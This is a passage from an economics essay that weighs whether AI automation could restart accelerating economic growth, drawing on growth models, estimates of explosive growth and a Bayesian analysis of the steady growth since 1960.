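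In the same model, the fall in birth rates could have ended the acceleration only because ideas were also getting harder to find. Roodman converts the American estimate from Bloom and colleagues into φ = −3 for his set-up. With that value, the economy still explodes if population is tied to output. If population instead grows by 1% a year regardless of output, total growth settles at about 2% a year, or 1% per person. At φ = −0.5, the value in Roodman's own example, capital, skills and technology feed one another strongly enough for the economy to explode even when population growth is fixed.

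If ideas are too hard to find, growth never accelerates. Kremer's assumption that land accounts for a third of production raises the critical value of φ, below which growth cannot accelerate, from −9 to −2. At φ = −3, growth would never have accelerated, even before the transition. So the explanation works only if land mattered less than Kremer assumed or ideas were easier to find in the past.

### New products as a brake on growth

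*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) proposes a model in which the economy grows steadily without any parameter needing an exact value. Firms do research to improve their own products, and the economy as a whole has increasing returns to the knowledge this produces, which would normally make growth accelerate. But higher profits attract new firms with new products. These firms split the market, so each firm has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of its research. Entry continues until the return on research in each firm is constant, and growth settles at a steady rate.

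On this view, steady growth doesn't depend on population growth. A larger population supports more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. That could explain why American growth hardly changed when population growth fell, which semi-endogenous theory can explain only if other factors offset the fall at the right times. The model is less useful for explaining the long acceleration before 1900, because it would need a separate reason why the number of products was not yet rising in step with population.

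In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) extend the idea to decreasing returns. If returns are increasing, an economy far from its steady rate should close a smaller fraction of the gap in a given time than an economy near it. They tested this prediction on a panel of countries since the industrial revolution and found evidence of increasing returns. The result supports one part of the theory, but does not directly support the claim that new firms cancel those returns.

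Davidson points out that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated. Under most parameter values, it also implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. The economist Philip Trammell found in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that nearly all models of this type have this problem. In them, an economy could quickly shrink its range of products, concentrate its research on those that remain, and produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time. If these models were right, some country or company would surely have stumbled on such a large gain, even with delays in moving researchers.

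Bloom and colleagues meant their case studies to settle the matter, since research productivity fell within individual products as well as in the whole economy. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) offers another explanation for this evidence. Improvements get harder within each product line until the firm runs out of ideas and leaves the market. A new firm then enters with a new line that has plenty of room for improvement. The number of firms grows in proportion to population, so growth stays steady even though every case study finds declining returns.

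Trammell thinks that most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity happened because ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson gives semi-endogenous models about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for recent steady growth, which seems reasonable because the rival models have odd consequences. Neither kind of model requires a special event in 1950 or 1960.

### Why birth rates fell

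Jones's simple model takes population growth as given, so it leaves out the demographic transition, which is supposed to have ended the acceleration. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil developed unified growth theory in 2000 to explain the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and that transition together.

For most of history, technology changed so slowly that schooling brought little reward, and parents used any extra income to raise more children. As the population grew, technology gradually sped up until educated workers earned noticeably more, and parents began to have fewer children and spend more on each. Galor argues that this shift from the number of children to their education was the main cause of the fall in births. In this theory, accelerating growth led to the fall in births that ended the acceleration, which would explain why birth rates fell after incomes took off.

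But smaller families need not slow the growth of ideas, because the children are better educated. In Roodman's example, technological progress reduces investment in births and raises investment in skills by the same proportion, and the two effects on output cancel exactly. The demographic transition ended the feedback only if skill per person is limited in a way that the number of people was not. American schooling has levelled off, which suggests that skill is limited in this way.

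Whether birth rates would stay low also depends on what parents respond to. In Galor and Weil's model, the reward for schooling rises with the speed of technological change, so if technology slowed down, that reward would shrink and birth rates might recover. In Roodman's version, parents respond to the level of technology, so birth rates would stay low even if growth stopped.

Low birth rates have other possible explanations, with different implications. Some economists blame taxes and transfers in Europe, and others think births could recover as the status of women improves. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, also notes that groups with large families could become a bigger share of the population. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children on average in recent decades.

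### What the explanations imply for this century

Semi-endogenous theory implies that if the temporary sources of growth ran out and the labour force kept growing by 1% a year, output per person would grow by about 0.3% a year. This conflicts with the sober forecast described at the start, in which output per person keeps growing at the historical American rate. On Jones's numbers, the 0.7% population growth in that forecast would eventually support growth of only about 0.2% a year in output per person, or 0.9% in total output.

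Population may not grow at all. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and in 2015–20 the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Jones worked out what happens if population shrinks at a constant rate η. The flow of ideas dries up before the stock of them has grown very far, and income per person approaches a fixed limit:

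final income = present income × (1 + growth now / (γη))^(γ/λ)

Here γ is λ/(1−φ). With growth of 1% a year now, a population shrinking by 1% a year, λ = 1 and γ = 1/3, income ends up at 4^(1/3) = 1.59 times its present level. Other plausible values raise this to 1.9. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" because living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. The same thing happens in Romer's model, although incomes reach 2.7 times their present level before they stagnate.

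The table applies the semi-endogenous formula to 2026–2100. It starts from the recent American growth rate of 1.2%, attributes all of that growth to new ideas, and uses λ = 1 and φ = −2.

| Growth in the number of researchers (% a year) | Income per person in 2100 (2026 = 1) | Growth per person in 2100 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

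If new products keep growth steady and the slowdown since 2007 is temporary, income should grow by roughly 2% a year, which would make it 4.3 times as high by 2100. The models with new products predict steady growth whether the population is constant or growing. Growth might continue even with a shrinking population if firms dropped products as it shrank, because research effort per product might then hold up. In Roodman's system, where output feeds every input, neither steady growth nor a gentle slowdown would last. Growth would eventually take off again or output would collapse.

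The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for some time. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. Jones estimates that as China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could rise by a factor of three to seven, which might add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century. Women were less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points. Together these gains would make up for a good part of the lost growth, but they too are temporary. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which also treats population as the fundamental source of growth, includes a case in which technological progress makes up for a declining population. AI that could do the work of researchers would have a much larger effect.

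The theories would be easiest to tell apart if research employment stopped growing in all the countries that produce new ideas. Semi-endogenous theory with φ at −2 predicts that the growth rate would then fall by half in about thirty years. If it stayed near 2%, that would be strong evidence against the theory. This test isn't possible yet because research employment outside the rich countries is still growing too fast.

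## How automation could restart accelerating growth

Growth may have stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to extra people. If so, machines that do people's work could restart the acceleration, because extra output does lead to extra machines. This is the main economic argument for expecting explosive growth. It relies on the same theory as the leading explanation of the slowdown, so anyone who accepts that explanation has some reason to take the forecast seriously. Much of the disagreement is about whether machines could do all the work or only most of it.

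### When output can build workers

Economists often write the output of an economy as:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and is about one third in rich countries. People can invest some of each year's output in more capital, but since the demographic transition, extra output has not led to more workers.

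Suppose that labour and technology are both fixed. People save 20% of output, 5% of the capital wears out each year, and capital starts out worth three years' output. Doubling the capital would raise output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) = 1.26, but it would double the amount that wears out each year. Output grows by 15% in total, then stops when replacing worn-out capital uses up all the saving. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which eventually adds nothing because nobody is left to use them.

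Now suppose that machines can do everything a worker does. Their number, M, takes the place of L:

Y = A · K^(1/3) · M^(2/3)

Doubling both K and M doubles output, which pays for twice as many new machines the next year. Output then grows at a constant rate even if technology never improves. The rate depends mainly on the cost of building a machine worker.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that if people save 20% of output, growth would reach 30% a year once a machine worker cost about $15,000. Their calculation used an American capital stock of $70 trillion, 165 million workers and an exponent of 0.7 on labour. They thought matching the computing power of a human brain would cost roughly the same amount at the hardware prices of the time.

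In the formula, a tenfold rise in cost cuts growth by about four-fifths. An artificial worker costing $150,000 would give growth of 6% a year, and one costing $1,500 would give 150%. Adding a $100,000 robot body to the $15,000 computer gives about 7%. These rates don't subtract wear and tear, which could cancel most of the growth at the higher costs. Higher estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times the estimate used here, so the calculation shows that explosive growth is possible without any new ideas, but not that it is likely.

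Better technology adds to this. The estimates behind semi-endogenous growth theory imply that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 26%. If machines also do the research, doubling their number doubles output directly, and the better technology raises it by another 26%, so output rises about 2.5-fold. Because output grows by more than the number of machines, each doubling of the machines makes the next one faster, and growth accelerates.

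In general, growth accelerates if the combined exponent of all the inputs that can be built with output, plus the gain from research, is more than 1. The gain from research, λ/(1−φ) in the earlier notation, is about one third.

| Situation | Inputs that output can build | Combined exponent | Gain from research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demographic transition | capital and people | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
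| Now | capital | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Full automation | capital and machine workers | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.28 |

The combined exponents in the first and last rows are below 1 because the supply of land is fixed. The first row uses the 10% share for natural resources from Roodman's example, and the last uses 5%, which is about their share today.

The first two rows agree with the earlier finding that falling birth rates ended the acceleration only because ideas were also getting harder to find. Davidson considers whether the growing difficulty of research could have ended the acceleration alone, in which case machine workers might not restart it. These numbers make that unlikely, because the gain from research would have had to fall below 0.1. He reached the same conclusion by comparing several growth models, though he remains unsure.

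The restarted acceleration would be slower than the historical one. If we ignore land and give research a constant share of output, the scale effect B is about 0.25, compared with Roodman's 0.55 for the past 12,000 years. An economy would then need about 120 years to go from 3% growth to 30%, but only about 13 years if it began at 15% because machine workers were already cheap. Whether growth becomes explosive this century therefore depends more on how cheap machine workers are at the start than on how much they speed up research.

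### Davidson's estimate and the question of precedent

Davidson's report put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied the chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced AI in time, which he put at more than 30%, by the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth, which he put at more than a third. He counted AI as sufficiently advanced if it greatly sped up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use.

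The first of these numbers is now mainly of historical interest. It was based partly on a 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave full automation by 2080 a chance of about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. AI has advanced much faster since then than most forecasters expected. The second number depends on economics and is less dated. By Davidson's reasoning, a reader who is sure that such AI will arrive in time would put the chance of explosive growth above a third.

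One objection is that 30% growth is far outside anything on record. Davidson answers that 3% growth was also unprecedented when it arrived, ten times the rate of 1400. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of semi-endogenous theory) reviewed Davidson's report and doubted this argument, because the ratio of modern to past growth depends on the ancient rate, which is uncertain and close to zero. If growth was once 0.03%, it has since risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. He argued that history is more reliable evidence that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

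Davidson partly agreed, but replied that economists in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out 3% growth and would have been wrong. That precedent seems a good enough reason not to dismiss a tenfold rise in the growth rate out of hand, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would make people about 700 times richer. Jones estimates that average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving.

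### Automating production, research or both

Full automation may not arrive all at once. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek worked out what happens if machines take over only production, only research, or both.

If machines do all the production while technology keeps improving at its old pace, growth settles at:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − combined exponent)

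Using the combined exponent from the table, with a steady population and technology improving by 1% a year, output now grows by 1% / (1 − 0.33) = 1.5% a year. If machines replaced workers and natural resources kept a 5% share, output would grow by 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 20% a year, more than ten times as fast, without any extra research. That figure is sensitive to the natural resource share, since a 10% share would halve it. If natural resources placed no limit on growth, the growth rate itself would rise by 1% of its value each year and double in about 70 years.

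Automating only research does less in the long run. On the usual estimates, it raises steady growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half, so if the population grew 1% a year, technology would grow 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. The temporary effect could be larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if software were as efficient as the brain. That capacity had been doubling every ten months for six years.

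Suppose all ten million worked on research and were as good at it as people. Research effort would double, and the growth rate of technology would at first double too, say from 1% to 2%. Growth would then gradually fall back as ideas got harder to find, leaving technology 26% above where it would otherwise have been. Further doublings of computing capacity would repeat the boost, so growth could stay high for as long as capacity kept expanding rapidly.

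Some kinds of research have much higher returns than the average. The gain from research is about 5 for computer chips, judging by how little research effort had to grow to keep up Moore's law, and a 2025 review by Eth and Davidson puts it above 1 for AI software. A field with a gain above 1 could speed up its own progress even if people still made everything else. But estimates for a single field leave out what it borrows from others. AI systems may also need new data from the rest of the economy, in which case the economy's growth would limit how fast they improve.

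Automated research has a smaller role in other theories. In some models, each inventor profits from a new product only until someone else improves on it. Faster research shortens that period, so firms invest less. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, automating part of the research process lowers growth.

They also point out that firms could start using machine workers before the machines become cheap, because rising wages make even expensive machines worth building. Under their formula, with capital's exponent at one third, a machine that could do everything an average worker does is worth building if it costs less than twice the capital each worker now uses. American capital comes to about $424,000 per worker, so the break-even price is roughly $850,000. At that price, firms would begin switching from human to machine workers, but growth would not be explosive.

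### When a few tasks still need people

The strongest objections concern what happens if people still have to do some tasks. Suppose that producing anything takes ten tasks in fixed proportions, and that a hundred workers are divided evenly among them. If machines take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, all hundred workers move to the tenth, which previously had ten, and output rises tenfold. After that, further improvements in the other nine tasks add nothing, and growth depends on how quickly people get better at the tenth.

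Tasks are rarely needed in exactly fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 0 for fixed proportions, and below 1 every task remains essential. If people keep a fraction f of the tasks and machines do the rest almost without limit, output rises by a factor of:

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The table gives the total rise in output, and the growth it implies if automation takes 10, 20 or 50 years.

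| Tasks left to people | σ | Output multiplied by | Over 10 years (% a year) | Over 20 years (% a year) | Over 50 years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 58 | 26 | 10 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 15 | 6 |

Partial automation can therefore produce explosive growth, but only for a while, and only if the automation happens quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu use this formula to argue that growth could be explosive even if people keep essential jobs. They think a σ low enough to prevent this is unlikely, because estimates for American capital and labour range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates describe how firms have replaced workers with existing machines, and may not apply to tasks that no machine can do. The formula also assumes almost unlimited machine work, which would take far more computers than exist. Erdil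 and Besiroglu note that output could rise at most tenfold if machines supplied only nine times as much work as people had.

The same arithmetic helps explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explosive. If σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks left to people falls by 1% of its value each year, output per person grows by a steady 2% a year, similar to the historical American rate. For growth to reach 30%, that share would have to fall by about 12% a year, so AI would have to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

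The gains also come late. Suppose machines take over 2% of the original tasks every year for fifty years, again with σ at 0.5. Growth is about 4% a year in the first five years, 8% shortly after year 20, and 32% between years 40 and 45, when the share of tasks left to people falls from 20% to 10%. An economy could therefore look fairly ordinary for decades whether it was heading for explosive growth or about to run into tasks it could not automate.

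Benjamin Jones thinks the second outcome is more likely. He helped develop the bottleneck argument in a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, which applied William Baumol's idea that the sectors hardest to improve come to dominate spending. He notes that in 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. Farming's share of American output has fallen from about half to a couple of percent because food became so cheap. The cost of computing has fallen by more than 30% a year, but economic growth has not sped up. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not make trips across town faster.

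Spending data give this view modest support. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. But this shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so bottlenecks of this kind have had little effect so far.

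Davidson replied that incomes could rise enormously before bottlenecks slowed growth. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world output per person when he wrote. Bringing everyone up to that level in 18 years would take growth of 30% a year and, in his view, little new infrastructure. This seems too optimistic, because much of what the rich buy is other people's time and homes in places where space is short. Davidson's other example is better. AI experts in medicine, law, teaching or engineering could serve everyone at once, and could guide plumbers and factory workers as they worked. Jones wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. Recent AI systems have made that judgement out of date, but his points about travel, mending broken bones and waiting for experimental results don't depend on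 it.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections

Factors other than bottlenecks could also prevent a restart. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth on its own.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation slows the use of AI | The gains give countries strong reasons not to restrict it | unlikely |
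| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Output could rise about 100-fold first | unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks bring the largest gains | unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Cheap machine workers can raise output without it | very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Statistical offices would adapt | unlikely |
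| Customers prefer human work | The preference would have to cover much of the economy | very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are still far away | very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. They rate none of the nine objections as strong, but together the objections matter. Suppose the five rated "unlikely" each have a 10% chance of being right, and the four rated "very unlikely" each have a 3% chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them held would be 0.9^5 × 0.97^4, or about 52%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect them to be correlated, which raises that chance.

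Critics sometimes underestimate the reply about research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the forecasts fail if returns to machines are even slightly below constant, because growth would then return to normal. But in the calculations above, if the gain from research is about a third, growth accelerates as long as the combined exponent of machines and capital exceeds about 0.68. The paper's stronger objection is that the gain might shrink as research expands far beyond its present scale. If the combined exponent were 0.95, the gain would have to fall below 0.05 to end the acceleration.

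Land and energy leave much room for growth. Built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the surface carries more than 5,000 times as much energy as people use. If output could rise 100-fold before land ran short, growth of 30% a year could last about 17 years, assuming firms can expand mines, power stations and factories as fast as everything else. China grew about 10% a year while it was copying existing methods, so 30% would require equipment to accumulate much faster than it has in any large country.

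Erdil and Besiroglu cite England as an example of failed regulation. From the 1780s to the 1840s it tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban and Parliament repealed it. That ban was meant to keep technology from foreigners, though, and the question now is whether governments would let AI replace their own doctors, drivers and civil servants. Benjamin Jones thinks displaced workers and owners of outdated equipment would resist, and notes that most people live in countries that have failed to adopt technologies already used in the most advanced economies. One country that allowed rapid automation might be enough to start explosive growth, as Davidson argues, but it would have to be a large country for the growth to show up in world figures.

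### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

The automation argument also predicts changes that economists can look for in advance. Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for them in a paper drafted in 2015 and published in 2021. He defined the singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year.

His model combines labour with information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. If σ between the two is below 1, labour holds the economy back however good computers become. If it is above 1, information capital takes a rising share of income and growth speeds up without limit. In a simulation with fixed labour, σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth stayed unremarkable for decades and went off the chart after about 70 years. Capital ended up with nearly all the income, yet wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80. (Trammell and Korinek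 are less sure about wages, which could fall in some of their models.)

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data up to about 2015. Two were positive, three were negative, and the most important, whether σ is above 1, was ambiguous. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes three of the six among 12 indicators that it updates monthly.

| Nordhaus's test | His result in 2017 | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
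|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | ambiguous | dropped, too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | positive | strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | negative | dropped, direction unclear |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | positive | mild to strong evidence |
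| Statistics miss rising productivity | negative | dropped, too hard to measure |

Even the two positive tests implied a distant date for explosive growth. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would take until around 2100 to reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation. Information capital would take more than a century to reach that level. Both projections extend the slow trends from before 2015, but the argument for a restart is that AI would speed them up. The tests are therefore better evidence that explosive growth had not begun than of when it would begin.

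Of Stanford's 12 indicators in July 2026, two counted as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Growth of output, of output per hour and of total factor productivity, the three measures that matter most here, were all neutral. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since an earlier version of the page. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

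The two strong results look less impressive because the lab compares recent values with a range centred on each indicator's 2010 level, so a trend that continued after 2010 can count as evidence. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were both already rising before 2010, and the lab describes each as continuing its historical trend. The recovery in information equipment is more interesting. Nordhaus found its share of capital falling, but it has since returned to its level of the early 2000s.

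### AI and output in 2025 and 2026

So far, AI has affected output mainly through investment. The IMF's forecast of 3.1% world growth in 2026 partly reflects spending on AI, but that rate is no higher than usual. *AI will drive the economy in 2026, for better or worse* (Naroff, 2026) attributes about a quarter of US growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related spending.

Building data centres raises output during construction, whether or not the computers later make anyone more productive. Futurism reports doubts at the bank Goldman Sachs and the consultancy TS Lombard that AI has raised American growth much, partly because money spent on Taiwanese chips adds to Taiwan's output instead. Projected AI investment for 2026 is $660 billion, more than 2% of American output. An economy can sustain that level of spending, but the spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising.

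The evidence on productivity is mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford lab, wrote in early 2026 that a productivity revival was under way, though Fortune (2026) reported his caution that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm it. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, told clients that AI was already making a large contribution, citing rising output and falling employment in information and communication industries. By July, Stanford's tracker still showed no break in the growth of output per hour in the US economy as a whole. Brown's claim and the tracker's result can both be true, since one fast-growing industry moves the national figure only a little.

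Gains from AI can also shrink before they reach customers. Futurism reports a concern that AI may speed up some workers without making supply chains more efficient, so that the gains stay largely inside individual companies. In software, for example, AI can write code quickly, but someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. Under the bottleneck argument, partial automation should produce such losses, but these losses don't show what would happen if AI took over the other tasks as well.

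Even a real acceleration might take time to appear in world growth, because it would probably begin in a few countries. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes clear national leaders in AI investment, performance and adoption, and notes that the industrial revolution let some countries pull away from the rest. If AI added three percentage points to growth in countries that produce a sixth of world output, world growth would rise by only half a point, no more than it usually varies from one decade to the next.

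## How much the steady decades should count in a forecast

Growth in 2025 and 2026 was close to its recent average, so a forecast for the rest of the century has to rely on longer records. About seventy years of good data show no acceleration, although poor data covering ten thousand years show a great deal of it. People who accept both records still draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much evidence seventy years provides.

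### Davidson's three stories

Davidson sorts forecasts into three stories. The standard story extends the steady growth of output per person at the frontier to 2100 and adds a little for population and catch-up growth. It is broad enough to include both a marked slowdown and a rise in growth to 4% a year. The explosive growth story extends the long acceleration of GWP, so that growth reaches 30% a year before 2100. The ignorance story extends neither trend. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so on this view it would be rash to rule out another increase.

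Going by the two records alone, Davidson holds the ignorance story. He then asks whether economic theory should change his view. Semi-endogenous theory, his preferred explanation of the steady decades, makes him think a slowdown is more likely if people go on doing the research, and explosive growth more likely if AI can replace them. He ends up regarding both stagnation and explosive growth as plausible.

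He found the theories that predict steady growth to 2100 the least convincing, which weakens the standard story, at least in its simplest form.

### Christiano and Vinding on the same doublings

Christiano argues in *Hyperbolic growth* that extending the recent slow growth indefinitely is more speculative than expecting the acceleration to resume. Having lived through a trend, he writes, makes extending it feel like common sense but doesn't make it any more responsible. He illustrated a resumed acceleration with these dates:

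| Doubling ends in | Years it takes | Growth required (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 2035 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 2040 | 5 | 15 |
| 2042 | 2 | 41 |
| 2043 | 1 | 100 |

Christiano offered the dates only as an example, and the economy is already behind this schedule. If the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, output would have to grow by about 8% a year from 2028 onward to double between 2025 and 2035.

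His more general rule is that very fast growth is "a few doublings" away, which he puts at 20 to 80 years. He thinks someone in 10,000 BC could have dated the industrial revolution fairly well from the doubling time of that period. Applied in 1960, when output had just doubled in 20 years, the rule would have predicted very fast growth some time between 1980 and 2040. Most of that period has passed without an acceleration, but it isn't over.

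The reader who replied to Christiano that growth may already have peaked was quoting Magnus Vinding's essay *The future of growth* (2017). According to the essay, growth had almost always sped up over three doublings of output, until the three doublings since 1965.

Vinding thinks the case is even stronger starting from 1955, when output was $5.43 trillion in 1990 dollars. Four doublings from there make just under $87 trillion, roughly the size of the present economy. The unadjusted growth rates given earlier imply fewer doublings, about 3.6 between 1955 and 2025, but that is still a long time for growth not to speed up.

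Fewer cases support this rule than "the entire history of economic growth" suggests. In Roodman's series, output doubled not quite twelve times between 10,000 BCE and 1950, or about four separate runs of three doublings. Nearly half of those doublings came before the year 1, when the figures are mostly guesses. Vinding (2022), in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, calls the pattern only weak evidence that growth is heading down, and uses it mainly against people who cite economic history as a reason to expect a new burst. The pattern is a good argument against them, because anyone who relies on the long record has to include its latest part.

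Vinding also argues that growth must fall to nearly zero fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. If output kept doubling about every 15 years for 3,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy equal to that of one person today. This shows the growth rate must peak at some point, but not that it already has. A new growth mode as fast as Hanson's would reach the limits sooner, within a century or two by Vinding's estimate.

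Some of Vinding's other reasons have held up poorly. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Vinding expected the end of Moore's law to hold back information technology, and thought the rapid growth in computing power used to train AI had stopped after 2018. But in Trammell and Korinek's figures, the capacity of Nvidia's chips doubled every ten months for six years. The record of output since the 1960s doesn't depend on any of this.

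### Years and doublings

The steady period looks trivial or substantial depending on how one measures time. The table uses Roodman's output figures for 10,000 BCE and 2019, extended to 2025 with the World Bank's growth rates.

| Period up to 2025 | Years | Share of years since 10,000 BCE | Doublings of output | Share of doublings since 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1950 | 75 | 0.6% | 4.0 | 26% |
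| from 1960 | 65 | 0.5% | 3.4 | 21% |
| from 1970 | 55 | 0.5% | 2.7 | 17% |

If the record starts a million years ago, the period since 1950 accounts for less than a hundredth of one percent of the years, but its share of the doublings falls only to about a fifth.

Whether to measure the steady period in years or in doublings of the economy depends on what causes growth to change. If big changes arrive by chance, with the same small probability each year, years are the right unit, and 75 years without one is unsurprising. In the ideas feedback loop, growth speeds up because the economy gets bigger, so doublings are the right unit. With Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, each doubling should raise the growth rate by 46%, and four doublings should raise it more than fourfold. The economy has grown enough since 1950 for that speedup to have appeared.

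Christiano also prefers to count in doublings. He points out that, counted this way, about half of history belongs to the periods of rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But the same measure creates a difficulty for him, because it makes the recent slow period a sixth or more of the record and much harder to dismiss as one generation's experience.

It also weakens the best precedent for a long pause, the thousand-year slowdown in Nielsen's population figures. Christiano's list has only one doubling of output between the years 0 and 1000, so a pause of that length covered about one doubling. The present pause has already lasted two or three doublings.

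### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the steady decades should move someone who began by expecting acceleration. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other

If growth kept accelerating after 1960, the expected rate for each decade is the median on Roodman's preferred curve, which rises from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 6.4% in the 2010s. If the acceleration ended, the expected rate is 3.7% a year in every decade, the average for 1960 to 2019. Both estimates have the benefit of hindsight because they use data from these decades.

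Actual growth will miss the expected figure by some random amount. We assume that the misses are normally distributed and independent from one decade to the next, and that their standard deviation, which we call noise, is the same under both hypotheses.

The squared misses add up to 20.9 for the accelerating curve and 2.5 for steady growth. The record is therefore likelier under steady growth by a factor of:

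exp((20.9 − 2.5) / (2 × noise²))

With noise of 2 percentage points, the factor is exp(2.3), or about 10. Someone who was 90% sure of continued acceleration had odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Dividing those odds by 10 gives 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of noise.

| Noise in a decade's average growth (points) | Record likelier under steady growth by a factor of | Chance that acceleration continues, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
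|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 47% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 26% | 76% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 36% | 84% |

The assumed noise matters far more than the prior. With noise of 1 point, the evidence virtually refutes acceleration whatever the prior, while with noise of 4 points it barely shifts someone who was 90% sure of acceleration.

The lower figures look more realistic. If annual growth rates were independent and varied as much as they have since 1990, the noise in a decade's average would be only about 0.4 percentage points. The much larger shocks in Roodman's model imply noise of at least 3 points at the 2019 level of output.

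Assuming large shocks does not easily reconcile the accelerating curve with the steady decades, though. If accelerating economies are turbulent and steady ones are calm, the calm is evidence for steady growth. With noise of 4 points for the curve and 1 point for steady growth, the record is about 2,000 times more likely under steady growth.

A better defence of the curve is that bad luck can last for several decades, so six decades contain less information than six independent observations. If they are worth only two, and the noise is 1 point, the factor against the curve drops from 10,000 to about 20, and someone who started with 90% confidence in the curve would end at about 30%. This seems the most reasonable way to keep some belief in a temporary pause, but it still requires a large change of mind.

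Two other choices affect the result. About 40% of the evidence against the curve comes from the 1960s, when growth was 3 percentage points above it. Someone who expects acceleration would hardly count that as a failure, and excluding the 1960s lowers the factor at noise of 2 from 10 to 4. Including the years from 2019 to 2025 strengthens the evidence against the curve. Growth was 2.9% a year, against about 7% on the curve, and counting those six years as one more decade cuts the 47% to about 10%.

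In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel also concluded that there is less reason to expect an explosion than others had supposed, partly because estimating a key parameter from more recent data may remove the prediction of hyperbolic growth.

### Why the calculation can't rule out a restart

If the acceleration ended, growth might never accelerate again, or it might stay steady until some new mechanism, such as the automation of most work, starts another acceleration. Growth would be steady in both cases from 1960 until the new mechanism arrived, so the steady decades are not evidence for one over the other.

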